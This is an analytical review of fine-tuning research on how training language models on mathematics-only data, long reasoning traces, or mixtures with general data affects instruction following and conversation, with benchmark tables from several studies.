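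In a follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), the same three researchers trained small models to apply text-replacement rules such as "iss → art", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They gave each model a million examples but varied the number of rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, despite seeing more than 3,000 examples per rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded.

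The rules also had to differ enough in kind. Some models learned only rules for highly regular strings, such as aaabbbccc. With 500 or fewer of these rules, the models never handled less regular strings.

GSM8K is extremely narrow by this standard, because its many different problems all amount to the same instruction, to work out the answer. The small string-rewriting models would presumably fail if trained on data that uniform. Hewitt and colleagues' models probably did better because they had already been pretrained on a huge range of text, while the string-rewriting models had only the examples in the experiment.

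Variety still matters after pretraining, though. *Only-IF* also describes training Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model, on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems. Other copies were trained on the same number of examples, drawn from both UltraInteract and OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions.

| Total examples | Share from OpenOrca in the mixture | IFEval, UltraInteract only | IFEval, mixture | Other tests, UltraInteract only | Other tests, mixture |
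|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | half | 25.3 | 43.9 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 40,000 | half | 24.0 | 46.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| 60,000 | a third | 22.0 | 46.7 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| 80,000 | a quarter | 24.7 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

Quadrupling the narrow data did not improve instruction following. Replacing some of the narrow data with OpenOrca, a general collection, raised the IFEval score by about 18 to 25 points and hardly changed the average on the other tests, which cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and reasoning. The choice of general data matters as well as the amount. Using Alpaca, another general collection, instead of OpenOrca gave lower IFEval scores, between 31.9 and 37.1.

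These results are compatible with those of Hewitt and colleagues because AlpacaEval measures whether a model answers the question sensibly, while IFEval measures only whether it obeys exact restrictions. Narrow training seems enough to get a base model to answer questions, but not to teach it to follow precise instructions well.

Some variety in the training data may even improve performance in the specialised domain. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a base model for code, on 20,000 coding examples, and it averaged 64.2% on four coding tests. When they replaced 2,000 of those examples with general instructions from Alpaca, the average rose to 67.1%, slightly above the 66.4% from training on 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 gave only 64.5%. These differences are small and one of the tests has just 164 problems, so the best proportion is uncertain, but the results show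 no sign that a little general data harmed coding performance.

### Newer base models

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment of the same kind. The researchers trained 12 base models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, two of them mathematical. The 12 tests included MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, as well as mathematics, coding, knowledge and exam questions.

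The general datasets Alpaca and UltraChat improved results fairly consistently, while the mathematics datasets mainly improved mathematics. Magicoder, a coding dataset, helped with a wider range of tests than the mathematics datasets did. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, however, training on Python produced worse general answers than training on mathematics. So mathematics isn't always better than code as preparation for other tasks. The particular examples probably matter more than the subject, since Magicoder's average 300 words, while Hewitt and colleagues' Python data consisted of short requests and bare code.

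Training on a wide range of subjects isn't enough either. Harada and colleagues found that training on FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, made models worse on most tests. One part of FLAN contains general knowledge questions on many subjects, but its examples average only 22 words and some of the answers are just yes or no. A model trained on them may well learn to be terse, which would hurt it in conversation even though the questions cover more subjects than GSM8K.

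Across the datasets, similarity in meaning between the training data and a test was a poor predictor of improvement (a correlation of 0.11, not statistically significant). Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was a better predictor. Training data with lower perplexity under the base model tended to bring larger gains.

Harada and colleagues also found that LIMA produced smaller gains than Alpaca or UltraChat. If that also holds for Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, Hewitt and colleagues compared their mathematics models with a fairly weak baseline, and the 23.7% figure would overstate how close those models came to a good assistant.

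### Instructions in the pretraining data

Developers increasingly include instructions and answers in pretraining data, so a base model may already have had some chat training, and mathematics fine-tuning might only bring out what it learned there. Hewitt and colleagues raise this objection and can't rule it out for Llama-2-7B. They also tested OLMo-7B, because its developers did not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining. The mathematics-trained OLMo won 30.3% of comparisons, while its base model won 4.7%, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on deliberately added instructions.

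But ordinary web pages also contain many questions followed by answers. LIMA took about three quarters of its examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and OLMo's pretraining text probably included many similar pages. This is compatible with Hewitt and colleagues' conclusion, since they argue that models learn to match answers to requests during pretraining. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) starts from a similar hypothesis, on the grounds that pretraining amounts to learning many tasks at once.

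The objection is stronger for recent models. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, already followed most IFEval instructions before fine-tuning, so a high score after mathematics training would be weak evidence that the training had taught it anything about following instructions. To measure what the training added, researchers would need to test the base model with the same prompts and format, and ideally repeat the experiment on a model whose pretraining data they could search for instructions.

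## Mathematics-only training on long reasoning traces

Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B learned to answer requests by training on school mathematics solutions only a few lines long. Reasoning models learn from reasoning traces that often run to thousands of tokens. Two research groups fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on long mathematics traces. Huan and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such traces makes a model forget general abilities. Ren and colleagues also saw scores for general abilities fall early in training, but with further training the scores rose above their starting level.

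### Two ways to train on the same problems

Huan and colleagues collected 47,000 mathematics problems, had Qwen3-32B solve them, and kept only the responses that reached the correct result. Qwen3-32B is a chat model that can write out long reasoning before its answer (thinking on) or answer directly (thinking off). They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on responses written with thinking on and another on responses written with thinking off.

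A third copy was trained with reinforcement learning (RL), without Qwen3-32B's solutions. It made 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded for correct final answers. All three training runs lasted about 140 updates.

| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
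| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| Average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Average | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
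| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| CoQA, questions in a dialogue | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval, spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Average | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

These averages come from the individual scores, because some of the published averages don't match them. (For RL on other reasoning, for example, the published figure is 60.0.)

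SFT with thinking enabled quadrupled the AIME 2024 score but lowered the IFEval score by 27 points. RL scored slightly higher on AIME and left IFEval almost unchanged. Both SFT models also got worse at programming.

Huan and colleagues illustrate the IFEval loss with a prompt that asks for an email telling the user's boss that the user is quitting. The email must have a title in double angle brackets, and the response must first copy out the request. The SFT model planned a polite email, then spent more than 3,000 tokens repeating itself about what should come first, and never wrote the email. The RL model copied the request and wrote a usable resignation, which most users would much prefer, although it also copied a sentence that the prompt said to leave out and, in the published version, put no brackets around its subject line.

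### Recomputing the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise these results with a Transferability Index so that they can compare models. The index is the average relative change outside mathematics as a percentage of the average relative change in mathematics, and they calculate it separately for other reasoning tests and for non-reasoning tests. For SFT with thinking on, the relative changes on the four non-reasoning tests are −0.83 (CoQA), −0.44 (MC-TACO), −0.39 (IFEval) and −0.94 (HaluEval), which average −0.65. The changes on the mathematics tests are 3.00, 2.98, 0.41 and −0.10, which average 1.57. Dividing −0.65 by 1.57 and multiplying by 100 gives a non-reasoning index of −41.

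| Model | Average relative change, mathematics | Average relative change, non-reasoning | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking on | +1.57 | −0.65 | −41 |
| SFT, thinking off | +0.18 | −0.45 | −250 |
| RL | +1.76 | +0.52 | +29 |

The model trained with thinking off has by far the worst index, but it lost less outside mathematics than the one trained with thinking on. Its index is so low because it gained very little in mathematics. The index reasonably measures how much a developer gives up for each unit of mathematical improvement, but it is misleading about damage to conversation, for which the middle column is more useful.

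Low starting scores cause a second problem, because they can turn a small absolute change into a large relative one. The RL model's index is +29, but it would be about +5 without CoQA, where the model's score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The thinking-off model's index for other reasoning is +742 because its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, even though the model got worse at programming and healthcare questions.

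Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a released model with 1.5 billion parameters, has the highest non-reasoning index in the paper, +104.5. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, gains that users would be unlikely to notice. Its IFEval score fell from 30.7 to 28.9.

### How much of the loss comes from the output format

The fall on CoQA from 10.0 to 1.7 may not mean that the model lost most of its ability to answer questions in a dialogue. The base model's 10.0 was already implausibly low, probably because of the scoring, and even Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable chat model, scored only 9.4 in the same evaluation.

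The best evidence comes from Qwen3-14B, the chat model that Qwen's developers made from the same base. Huan and colleagues tested it with thinking on and with thinking off:

| Test | Qwen3-14B, thinking off | Qwen3-14B, thinking on | Mathematics-only SFT, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| MC-TACO | 74.9 | 66.1 | 38.2 |

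Turning on thinking in a finished chat assistant lowered its CoQA score by more than 40 points and its IFEval score by almost 48, even though this doesn't change the model's weights and so can't make it forget anything. The mathematics-only model did nearly as well as the assistant in this mode on CoQA, IFEval and HaluEval, so most of its apparent losses on these tests could come from how the evaluation handles long reasoning. On MC-TACO, however, the assistant with thinking on still did much better than the mathematics-only model.

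The HaluEval score of 2.3% also suggests that the scoring software usually failed to find an answer, since the questions are yes-or-no and a model that guessed would get about half of them right. Ren and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B-Base on HaluEval, and its score rose from 54.7% to 76.0% after one pass over their mathematics traces.

The falls on OlympiadBench are odd, because a model that quadruples its score on one set of competition problems would not be expected to get worse at another. A difference in software may partly explain them, since Huan and colleagues used one package for AIME and MATH500 and another for OlympiadBench, CoQA, HaluEval and MC-TACO.

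Long reasoning can't explain all of these results, though. The SFT model trained with thinking off had no traces to imitate, yet it scored 41.4 on IFEval, less than half of what Qwen3-14B scored with thinking off. The resignation email was also a real failure, because the response contained no email. The CoQA result seems to be very weak evidence about dialogue, and the IFEval result seems to combine a real loss with an unknown amount of scoring error.

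### Recovery with longer training

Ren and colleagues used a similar method. They generated long traces for 20,480 mathematics problems with Qwen3-32B and kept only the traces with correct answers. An important difference is that, for IFEval and AlpacaEval, they deleted the thinking text and scored only what came after it, so a model didn't lose marks for breaking a word limit in its reasoning.

After one pass over the data, the AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 44.3, while IFEval fell from 64.2 to 54.3 and the average AlpacaEval reward fell from 0.53 to 0.42. There was still a loss with cleaner scoring, but it was much smaller than the one Huan and colleagues reported.

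In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues trained for eight passes, or 640 updates, and tested the model along the way. The table shows averages over three runs with different random seeds. (The one-pass result above comes from a separate, shorter run, so it differs a little from the figures at 80 updates.)

| Updates | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward | Average length of IFEval responses, tokens |
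|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 14.7 | 64.2 | 0.53 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 35.6 | −1.94 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 45.4 | −0.30 | 14,000 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 58.2 | 0.53 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 1.03 | 6,900 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 1.32 | 4,200 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 1.49 | 3,800 |

Performance was lowest after only about 5,000 examples. By then the model's responses to IFEval prompts averaged 28,300 tokens, though most of those prompts need no more than a page of text. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses must have been cut off before they reached an answer. Much of the drop in performance therefore came from the model not ending its responses soon enough.

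Ren and colleagues think that a model learns what long reasoning looks like before it learns how to use it. They compare two responses to the same geometry problem. After 40 updates, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, noted several times that it was stuck, and continued until it reached the token limit. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error, noticed that a second method gave a different result, and found and corrected the mistake. The endless planning of the resignation email looks a lot like the earlier stage.

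Training length probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement between the two studies. Huan and colleagues trained for about 140 updates, with larger batches and the same learning rate. In Ren and colleagues' runs, a model at that stage was well past the worst of the dip and scored about 60 on IFEval, not 42. The scoring of thinking text probably accounts for much of the remaining difference, and the way the models generated their answers might too. Huan and colleagues always took the most probable next token on IFEval, which makes endless loops more likely, whereas Ren and colleagues sampled with some randomness.

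The recovery also occurred when Ren and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher instead of Qwen3-32B. When they trained on coding traces instead of mathematics, IFEval fell from 64.2 to 44.2 after 20 updates, then rose to 73.7 by the end of training, while the AlpacaEval reward finished at 1.76. So the dip seems to come from learning long traces in general rather than from mathematics. Its depth and timing also depend on the learning rate and training schedule.

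These results don't show that a chat model would recover its earlier conversational behavior. Qwen3-14B-Base had never had chat training, so the rise in its AlpacaEval reward from 0.53 to about 1.4 or 1.5 reflects a new ability to write better answers. The base model was also easy to improve on. Its IFEval responses averaged 3,700 tokens, which suggests that it often kept writing after it had finished answering. The trained model's IFEval score looks modest next to that of the chat model Qwen3-14B, which scored 90.5 with thinking off in the evaluation by Huan and colleagues.

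### The same problems with different answers

To find out which part of the training data mattered, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each, for eight passes. The first was the set of long traces. The second had the same responses with the thinking removed, leaving only the step-by-step solution that Qwen3-32B had written after it. The third had the same problems with solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. These human-written solutions are usually short and vary in quality, and some are missing steps.

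The fourth dataset consisted of long traces for Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 9 can be combined as 3 × 5 + 9 to reach 24. The game takes a lot of trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
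| Long traces with solutions | 66.0 | 95.1 | 55.1 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| Same solutions, no traces | 17.0 | 82.4 | 40.3 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| Human solutions | 14.0 | 74.8 | 20.4 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| Countdown traces | 41.7 | 91.5 | 43.8 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

Removing the traces gave the best results on both tests of general conversation but eliminated nearly all of the gain on AIME. Conversation also improved almost immediately. After 40 updates, the model trained without traces had an AlpacaEval reward of 1.97, while the model trained with them was still at −0.24.

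Part of the reason may be that Qwen3-32B is a chat model and writes its mathematics solutions as an assistant would, with a clear explanation and a definite end. Training on them is therefore also training on an assistant's prose. After 320 updates, the trained model had at least learned to end its responses, which averaged about 500 tokens on IFEval, down from 3,700.

This result is hard to reconcile with the thinking-off model that Huan and colleagues trained. Both groups fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on Qwen3-32B's solutions without traces, yet the IFEval scores were 41.4 in one study and 71.7 in the other. Training length can't be the reason, because the higher-scoring model had already reached 69.1 after 160 updates. One group turned thinking off when generating the solutions and the other deleted it afterwards, but that difference seems too small to explain a 30-point gap. The prompt format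 or the scoring is a more likely cause, especially since the HaluEval scores were 3.3 and 70.9.

The human solutions made the model worse even at mathematics. They did the same to Qwen3-8B-Base. Its IFEval score fell from 54.8 to 40.8 after 40 updates and was 37.8 at the end, so longer training doesn't always bring a recovery.

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the solutions, which is plausible, but the human solutions also differ from Qwen3-32B's in length, style and author, and the experiment can't separate these factors. A Qwen3 base model can probably predict Qwen3-32B's writing better than text by many different people. Harada and colleagues found that models tended to gain more from training data that the base model already predicted well, so predictability could explain part of the difference. To isolate quality, researchers could delete steps from Qwen3-32B's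 solutions and train on the damaged versions.

The Countdown result is the most surprising. Training on traces from a toy game nearly tripled the AIME 2024 score and raised the AlpacaEval reward almost as much as training on traces about real mathematics did. The model seems to have learned largely habits from long traces, such as trying something, checking it and going back, rather than mathematical content. However, the IFEval score fell by about three points.

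### Smaller models and other families

Ren and colleagues also trained three smaller Qwen3 base models on the long traces, and on the same solutions without them.

| Base model | AIME 2024, before → after long traces | IFEval: before / long traces / no traces | AlpacaEval reward: before / long traces / no traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 35.0 / 33.7 / 40.6 | −4.99 / −2.53 / 0.36 |
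| Qwen3-4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 49.2 / 47.7 / 55.9 | −2.21 / 0.05 / 1.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 54.8 / 56.6 / 63.7 | −0.13 / 0.92 / 1.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 64.2 / 68.9 / 71.7 | 0.53 / 1.42 / 2.11 |

Training on the long traces did not improve the smallest model's performance in competition mathematics and made it slightly worse at following instructions. Its responses also remained too long, still averaging 10,500 tokens on IFEval after 640 updates, compared with 3,900 for the 14B model.

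On a prompt about learning badminton, the 1.7B model restated the basic rules several times, digressed to equipment and playing surfaces, and explained scoring with the tennis terms "deuce" and "advantage". The 14B model covered the aim of the game, the scoring and the basic strokes in order, with one small mistake. When trained without traces, the 1.7B model improved on both conversational tests, so it was large enough to benefit from mathematics data but too small to benefit from long reasoning.

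Factors other than model size also matter. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, which is larger than any of these Qwen models, improved from 53.7 to 80.3 on MATH500 after training on the long traces, and its AlpacaEval reward rose from −0.84 to 0.93. But its IFEval score fell from 51.1 to 46.9 and didn't recover, whereas training without the traces raised it slightly, to 52.6. Countdown traces were worse for this model. They left IFEval at 39.6 and hardly improved its mathematics, perhaps because it didn't know enough mathematics for better search habits to help much.

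IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base is a clearer exception. Its IFEval score dropped from 55.2 to 26.5 after 20 updates and recovered only to 42.3 by the end, although its AIME score rose from 36.3 to 54.7. Google's Gemma3-27B-Base started at 36.2 on IFEval and ended slightly higher, at 38.5, and its AlpacaEval reward rose from −6.69 to −0.69.

The AlpacaEval reward rose for all seven of these models, but the IFEval score rose for only three. Similarly, base models trained on short mathematics solutions gave sensible answers to general requests but did not learn to follow exact instructions. The rewards warrant some caution because they are not corrected for response length, but two other reward models showed similar trends.

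Long-trace training also weakened refusals of harmful requests, and did so much more than training on the same solutions without the traces.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Ren and colleagues ran their own comparison of SFT and RL, using the same base model, problems, batch size, maximum response length and number of updates for both. In RL, they tried two versions of a reward for separating the thinking from the final answer, one given only when the answer was correct and the other given regardless.

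| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| SFT on long traces | 66.0 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| RL, format reward only if correct | 19.7 | 65.9 | 0.68 |
| RL, format reward always | 17.0 | 69.7 | 0.58 |

Here SFT was far better at mathematics and about as good at following instructions, which looks like the opposite of what Huan and colleagues found. But this RL run was weak. Huan and colleagues' RL run started from the same base model and reached 55.7 on AIME 2024 with less than a quarter as many updates. Ren and colleagues note that RL is sensitive to the design of the reward, that they didn't match the total computation, and that their result doesn't show SFT to be better in general. In both studies, RL on mathematics didn't lower the IFEval score.

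Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 released reasoning models. All nine SFT models in their main table have a negative index on non-reasoning tests, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. This is weaker evidence for RL than it seems, because the SFT models usually had much more non-reasoning ability to lose. Seven of the nine started from chat models, while all six RL models started from base models.

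The SFT model s1.1-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its IFEval score fell from 80.0 to 40.2. The RL model SimpleRL-7B started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, and its score barely changed, from 47.4 to 48.4. Because s1.1-7B started much higher, the final scores were only about eight points apart.

The seven SFT models with chat parents are still useful because they test retention, which the controlled experiments can't. All seven scored lower on IFEval than their parents, by 3 to 57 points and by 33 on average. The low score of Qwen3-14B with thinking on suggests the scoring exaggerates these losses. But Tang and colleagues also found large falls in chat models that other groups had fine-tuned on mathematics, so the losses are unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the scoring.

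General-Reasoner, an RL model that also started from Qwen3-14B-Base, allows a fairer comparison of the two methods. Its training data cover business and chemistry as well as mathematics. Huan and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to the same questions, 232,000 in all, and used them for SFT. The SFT model scored 31.7 on IFEval, the RL model 72.0 and the base model 69.2. The SFT model's score fell despite the wider range of subjects, although the way the evaluation treats reasoning text may again have lowered it.

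There are exceptions in both directions. LIMO-32B, an SFT model, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, both score about 57 on AIME 2024. On IFEval, LIMO lost only 3 points compared with its chat parent, while DAPO scored 59.8, 24 points below its base model's 83.8. Averaged over the four non-reasoning tests, the relative loss was 8% for LIMO and 32% for DAPO. Their published indices are still nearly identical, at −6.7 and −6.8, because the index divides by the relative gain in mathematics, which was larger for DAPO because it started from much lower scores.

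In the 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues now credit on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, rather than RL itself. They conclude that it helps in both RL and supervised learning. That would explain why RL usually did little harm, since it only makes some of the model's existing ways of answering more likely.

But off-policy data isn't always harmful. The solutions without traces that Ren and colleagues used were also off-policy, because Qwen3-32B wrote them, and they raised scores on both IFEval and AlpacaEval in all four Qwen3 base models. Neither study tested whether they would do the same for a chat model, which has already been trained to respond as an assistant.

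## Mathematics alone compared with mixed data

Dong and colleagues made an early direct comparison between training on mathematics alone and training on a mix of mathematics, code and conversation. They used LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The mathematics data were 110,142 worked solutions to about 7,500 GSM8K problems. The other data were 20,022 coding examples and 86,060 examples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT or other chatbots. At each size, they trained a separate model on each dataset and another on all three together, always with three passes over the data.

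| Training data | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MT-Bench | 13B: GSM8K | 13B: MT-Bench | 33B: GSM8K | 33B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 11.10 | 5.88 | 14.02 | 6.13 | 26.06 | 6.63 |
| Mathematics only | 49.10 | 2.53 | 51.40 | 2.54 | 57.91 | 3.18 |
| Code only | 4.51 | 4.30 | 5.15 | 3.53 | 6.06 | 4.18 |
| All three mixed | 47.53 | 5.76 | 50.94 | 5.73 | 56.69 | 6.07 |

At 7B, the mixed model scored 1.57 percentage points lower on GSM8K than the model trained on mathematics alone, a difference of about 21 of the 1,319 test problems, but 3.23 points higher on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. At 13B it scored 0.46 percentage points lower on GSM8K and 3.19 points higher on MT-Bench, and at 33B the differences were 1.22 and 2.89. For almost any use that involves talking to people, the gain in conversation far outweighs the loss in mathematics.

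Models trained on mixed data also scored slightly lower on conversation than models trained on conversations alone, by 0.12 points at 7B, 0.40 at 13B and 0.56 at 33B. If the drop occurred because the models were too small to hold several skills, the largest model should have lost the least.

The mixed models kept all the mathematics data and were trained on about twice as many examples in total, so the table doesn't show what happens when conversations replace some of the mathematics. The experiments with Mistral-7B and OpenOrca held the total fixed, and general data helped there too. The mixture also included code, and training on code alone produced better MT-Bench scores than training on mathematics alone.

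Because these were base models, the score of 2.53 mostly reflects an ability the model never acquired. Dong and colleagues' table has no MT-Bench scores from before fine-tuning, but Zheng and colleagues measured 2.61 for LLaMA-13B without any fine-tuning. The mathematics-only 13B model scored 2.54, so fine-tuning seems to have left its score about the same, although the two evaluations may have used different prompts.

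### Amount and proportion

To find out how much data each ability needs, Dong and colleagues also trained models on a quarter, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and a 256th of each dataset. Mathematics kept improving up to the full dataset. Conversation improved sharply between 336 and 1,344 examples and only slowly after that. The other 85,000 or so examples did little for the MT-Bench score, though they may have taught the models things that the benchmark's 80 questions don't test.

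Mixing helped when data were scarce but hurt when they were plentiful. For the 7B model, the effect reversed somewhere between 3,400 and 13,500 total examples. A supplementary experiment used factual questions, translation and labelling names in text. With an eighth of the data, the 7B model's F1 score on the factual questions was 13.6 after training on those questions alone and 21.4 after training on all three tasks. With the full data, the scores were 33.5 and 32.1.

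The benefit at small scale could have come from mathematics and code in the ShareGPT conversations. Dong and colleagues tested this by removing every conversation tagged as mathematics or code, which cut the set from 86,000 conversations to 63,000. The benefit remained, and the conflict at large scale shrank. They suggest that the variety of the conversations explains the benefit. They also suggest that the conflict arises partly because the mathematics and code in the conversations are written in a different style from the specialised datasets.

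They then varied the proportions. When they kept all the conversations and added anything from a 256th to all of the mathematics and code, MT-Bench scores didn't change significantly. The same was true when they kept only 1,344 conversations, which at the lowest proportion made up about 1% of the training examples. This suggests that the percentage of conversations matters less than having at least a thousand or so good ones. Mathematics scores also changed little with the proportion of conversations, but coding scores fluctuated.

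### Order and dual-stage training

Dong and colleagues also trained on the datasets one after another, first code, then mathematics, then conversations. The 7B model's MT-Bench score was 5.72, about the same as with mixing, but the conversation training damaged its mathematics, leaving a GSM8K score of 31.39, compared with 49.10 for mathematics alone. They always put conversations last. Training on mathematics after conversations would have been closer to fine-tuning a finished assistant on mathematics.

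Their remedy, dual-stage mixed fine-tuning, has three steps:

1. Train the base model on all the mathematics and code together.
2. Take a small fraction, k, of the mathematics and code data. With k = 1/256, this is 430 mathematics examples and 78 coding examples.
3. Mix those examples into the full set of conversations and continue training on the result.

The small sample helps the model retain its specialised skills while it learns to converse. When k = 0, the method is ordinary two-stage training, which the table includes for comparison.

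| Training order | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MT-Bench | 13B: GSM8K | 13B: MT-Bench | 33B: GSM8K | 33B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything mixed at once | 47.53 | 5.76 | 50.94 | 5.73 | 56.69 | 6.07 |
| Code, then mathematics, then conversations | 31.39 | 5.72 | 39.12 | 5.93 | 47.27 | 6.73 |
| Mathematics and code, then conversations | 32.60 | 6.02 | 40.48 | 5.93 | 44.24 | 6.43 |
| Dual-stage, k = 1/256 | 41.92 | 6.08 | 46.47 | 6.03 | 56.36 | 6.73 |

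The 508 extra examples made up less than 0.6% of the second-stage data, yet they raised GSM8K scores by 6 to 12 points over ordinary two-stage training. Coding scores rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points, and MT-Bench scores didn't fall.

Whether the method beats simple mixing depends on the model. At 33B it scored 0.66 higher on MT-Bench and a third of a point lower on GSM8K. At 7B it gained 0.32 on MT-Bench but lost 5.61 points on GSM8K, so a developer who cares mainly about mathematics would do better with the simple mixture. Increasing k from 1/256 to 1/4 improved the specialised skills but weakened conversation. MT-Bench scores fluctuate enough that Dong and colleagues averaged three runs, so differences of about 0.1 probably mean little.

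### Why 1,000 problems seemed to work better

Hewitt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K problems could turn a base model into a usable assistant, which seems hard to reconcile with an MT-Bench score of 2.53.

The amount of training may partly explain the difference. Hewitt and colleagues' models processed at most 20,000 examples, counting repeats, in about 310 updates. Dong and colleagues' mathematics models processed about 330,000, which takes about 2,600 updates at the batch size of 128 given in their appendix, or about 21,000 at the batch size of 16 given in their main text. Hewitt and colleagues also chose the length of training to suit conversation, whereas Dong and colleagues simply tested the model after the third pass. Longer training on one kind of answer could well make a model use that style on unrelated questions.

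The scoring also matters, because a model could clearly improve on its base and still get a low mark. Hewitt and colleagues' mathematics-trained Llama still lost about three out of four comparisons with a fairly weak assistant. MT-Bench also includes follow-up questions, which neither group's mathematics data prepared a model to answer.

MT-Bench's mathematics questions can't explain the low score, since they should have favoured a model trained on mathematics. Training length seems the most likely cause, but neither group tested it. Dong and colleagues trained models on 1,720 mathematics examples, about as many as Hewitt and colleagues used, but report only the mathematics scores. Running MT-Bench on those models would test this with little extra work.

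### How small the general share can be

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) tested much smaller shares of a second task. The model, Flan-T5-Base, has 250 million parameters and had already learned to follow instructions for many language tasks. The mathematics data were linear equations such as "Solve 24=1601c-1605c for c." The second task was MultiNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

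| Training data | MultiNLI share | Equations solved | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mathematics only | 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Mixed 1:1 | 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| Mixed 3:1 | 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| Mixed 7:1 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| Mixed 15:1 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| MultiNLI only | 100% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

A share of 6.2% was enough to keep MultiNLI accuracy above its starting level, but this is weak evidence about dialogue. The task has only three possible answers, so random guessing would get about a third right. The mathematics-only model scored 16.5%, which is so far below chance that it had probably often stopped giving valid labels. A few examples may be enough to get a model to answer with one of three labels again, while a conversation requires a different kind of reply to almost every message.

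The mixed models had also practised MultiNLI, the task on which Reynolds tested them, and the experiment has no third task to show whether MultiNLI examples protect anything else. Because the mathematics set was so large, a 6.2% share of MultiNLI still meant a lot of practice, at about 26,000 examples per pass, or nearly 80,000 over the three passes.

The claim that mixing does not reduce mathematical accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Reynolds ran each experiment only once, and the small model still failed on 88% of the equations. A version with three times as many parameters, trained on about five times as many equations, solved 90.8%, so mixing might reduce accuracy in a model that can learn the task properly.

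### Replaying general instructions in chat models

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) is a better test of retention because its experiments started from finished chat models. The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on narrow but non-mathematical data, which consisted of 9,600 short factual questions and answers taken either from biomedical articles or from documents about energy and engineering.

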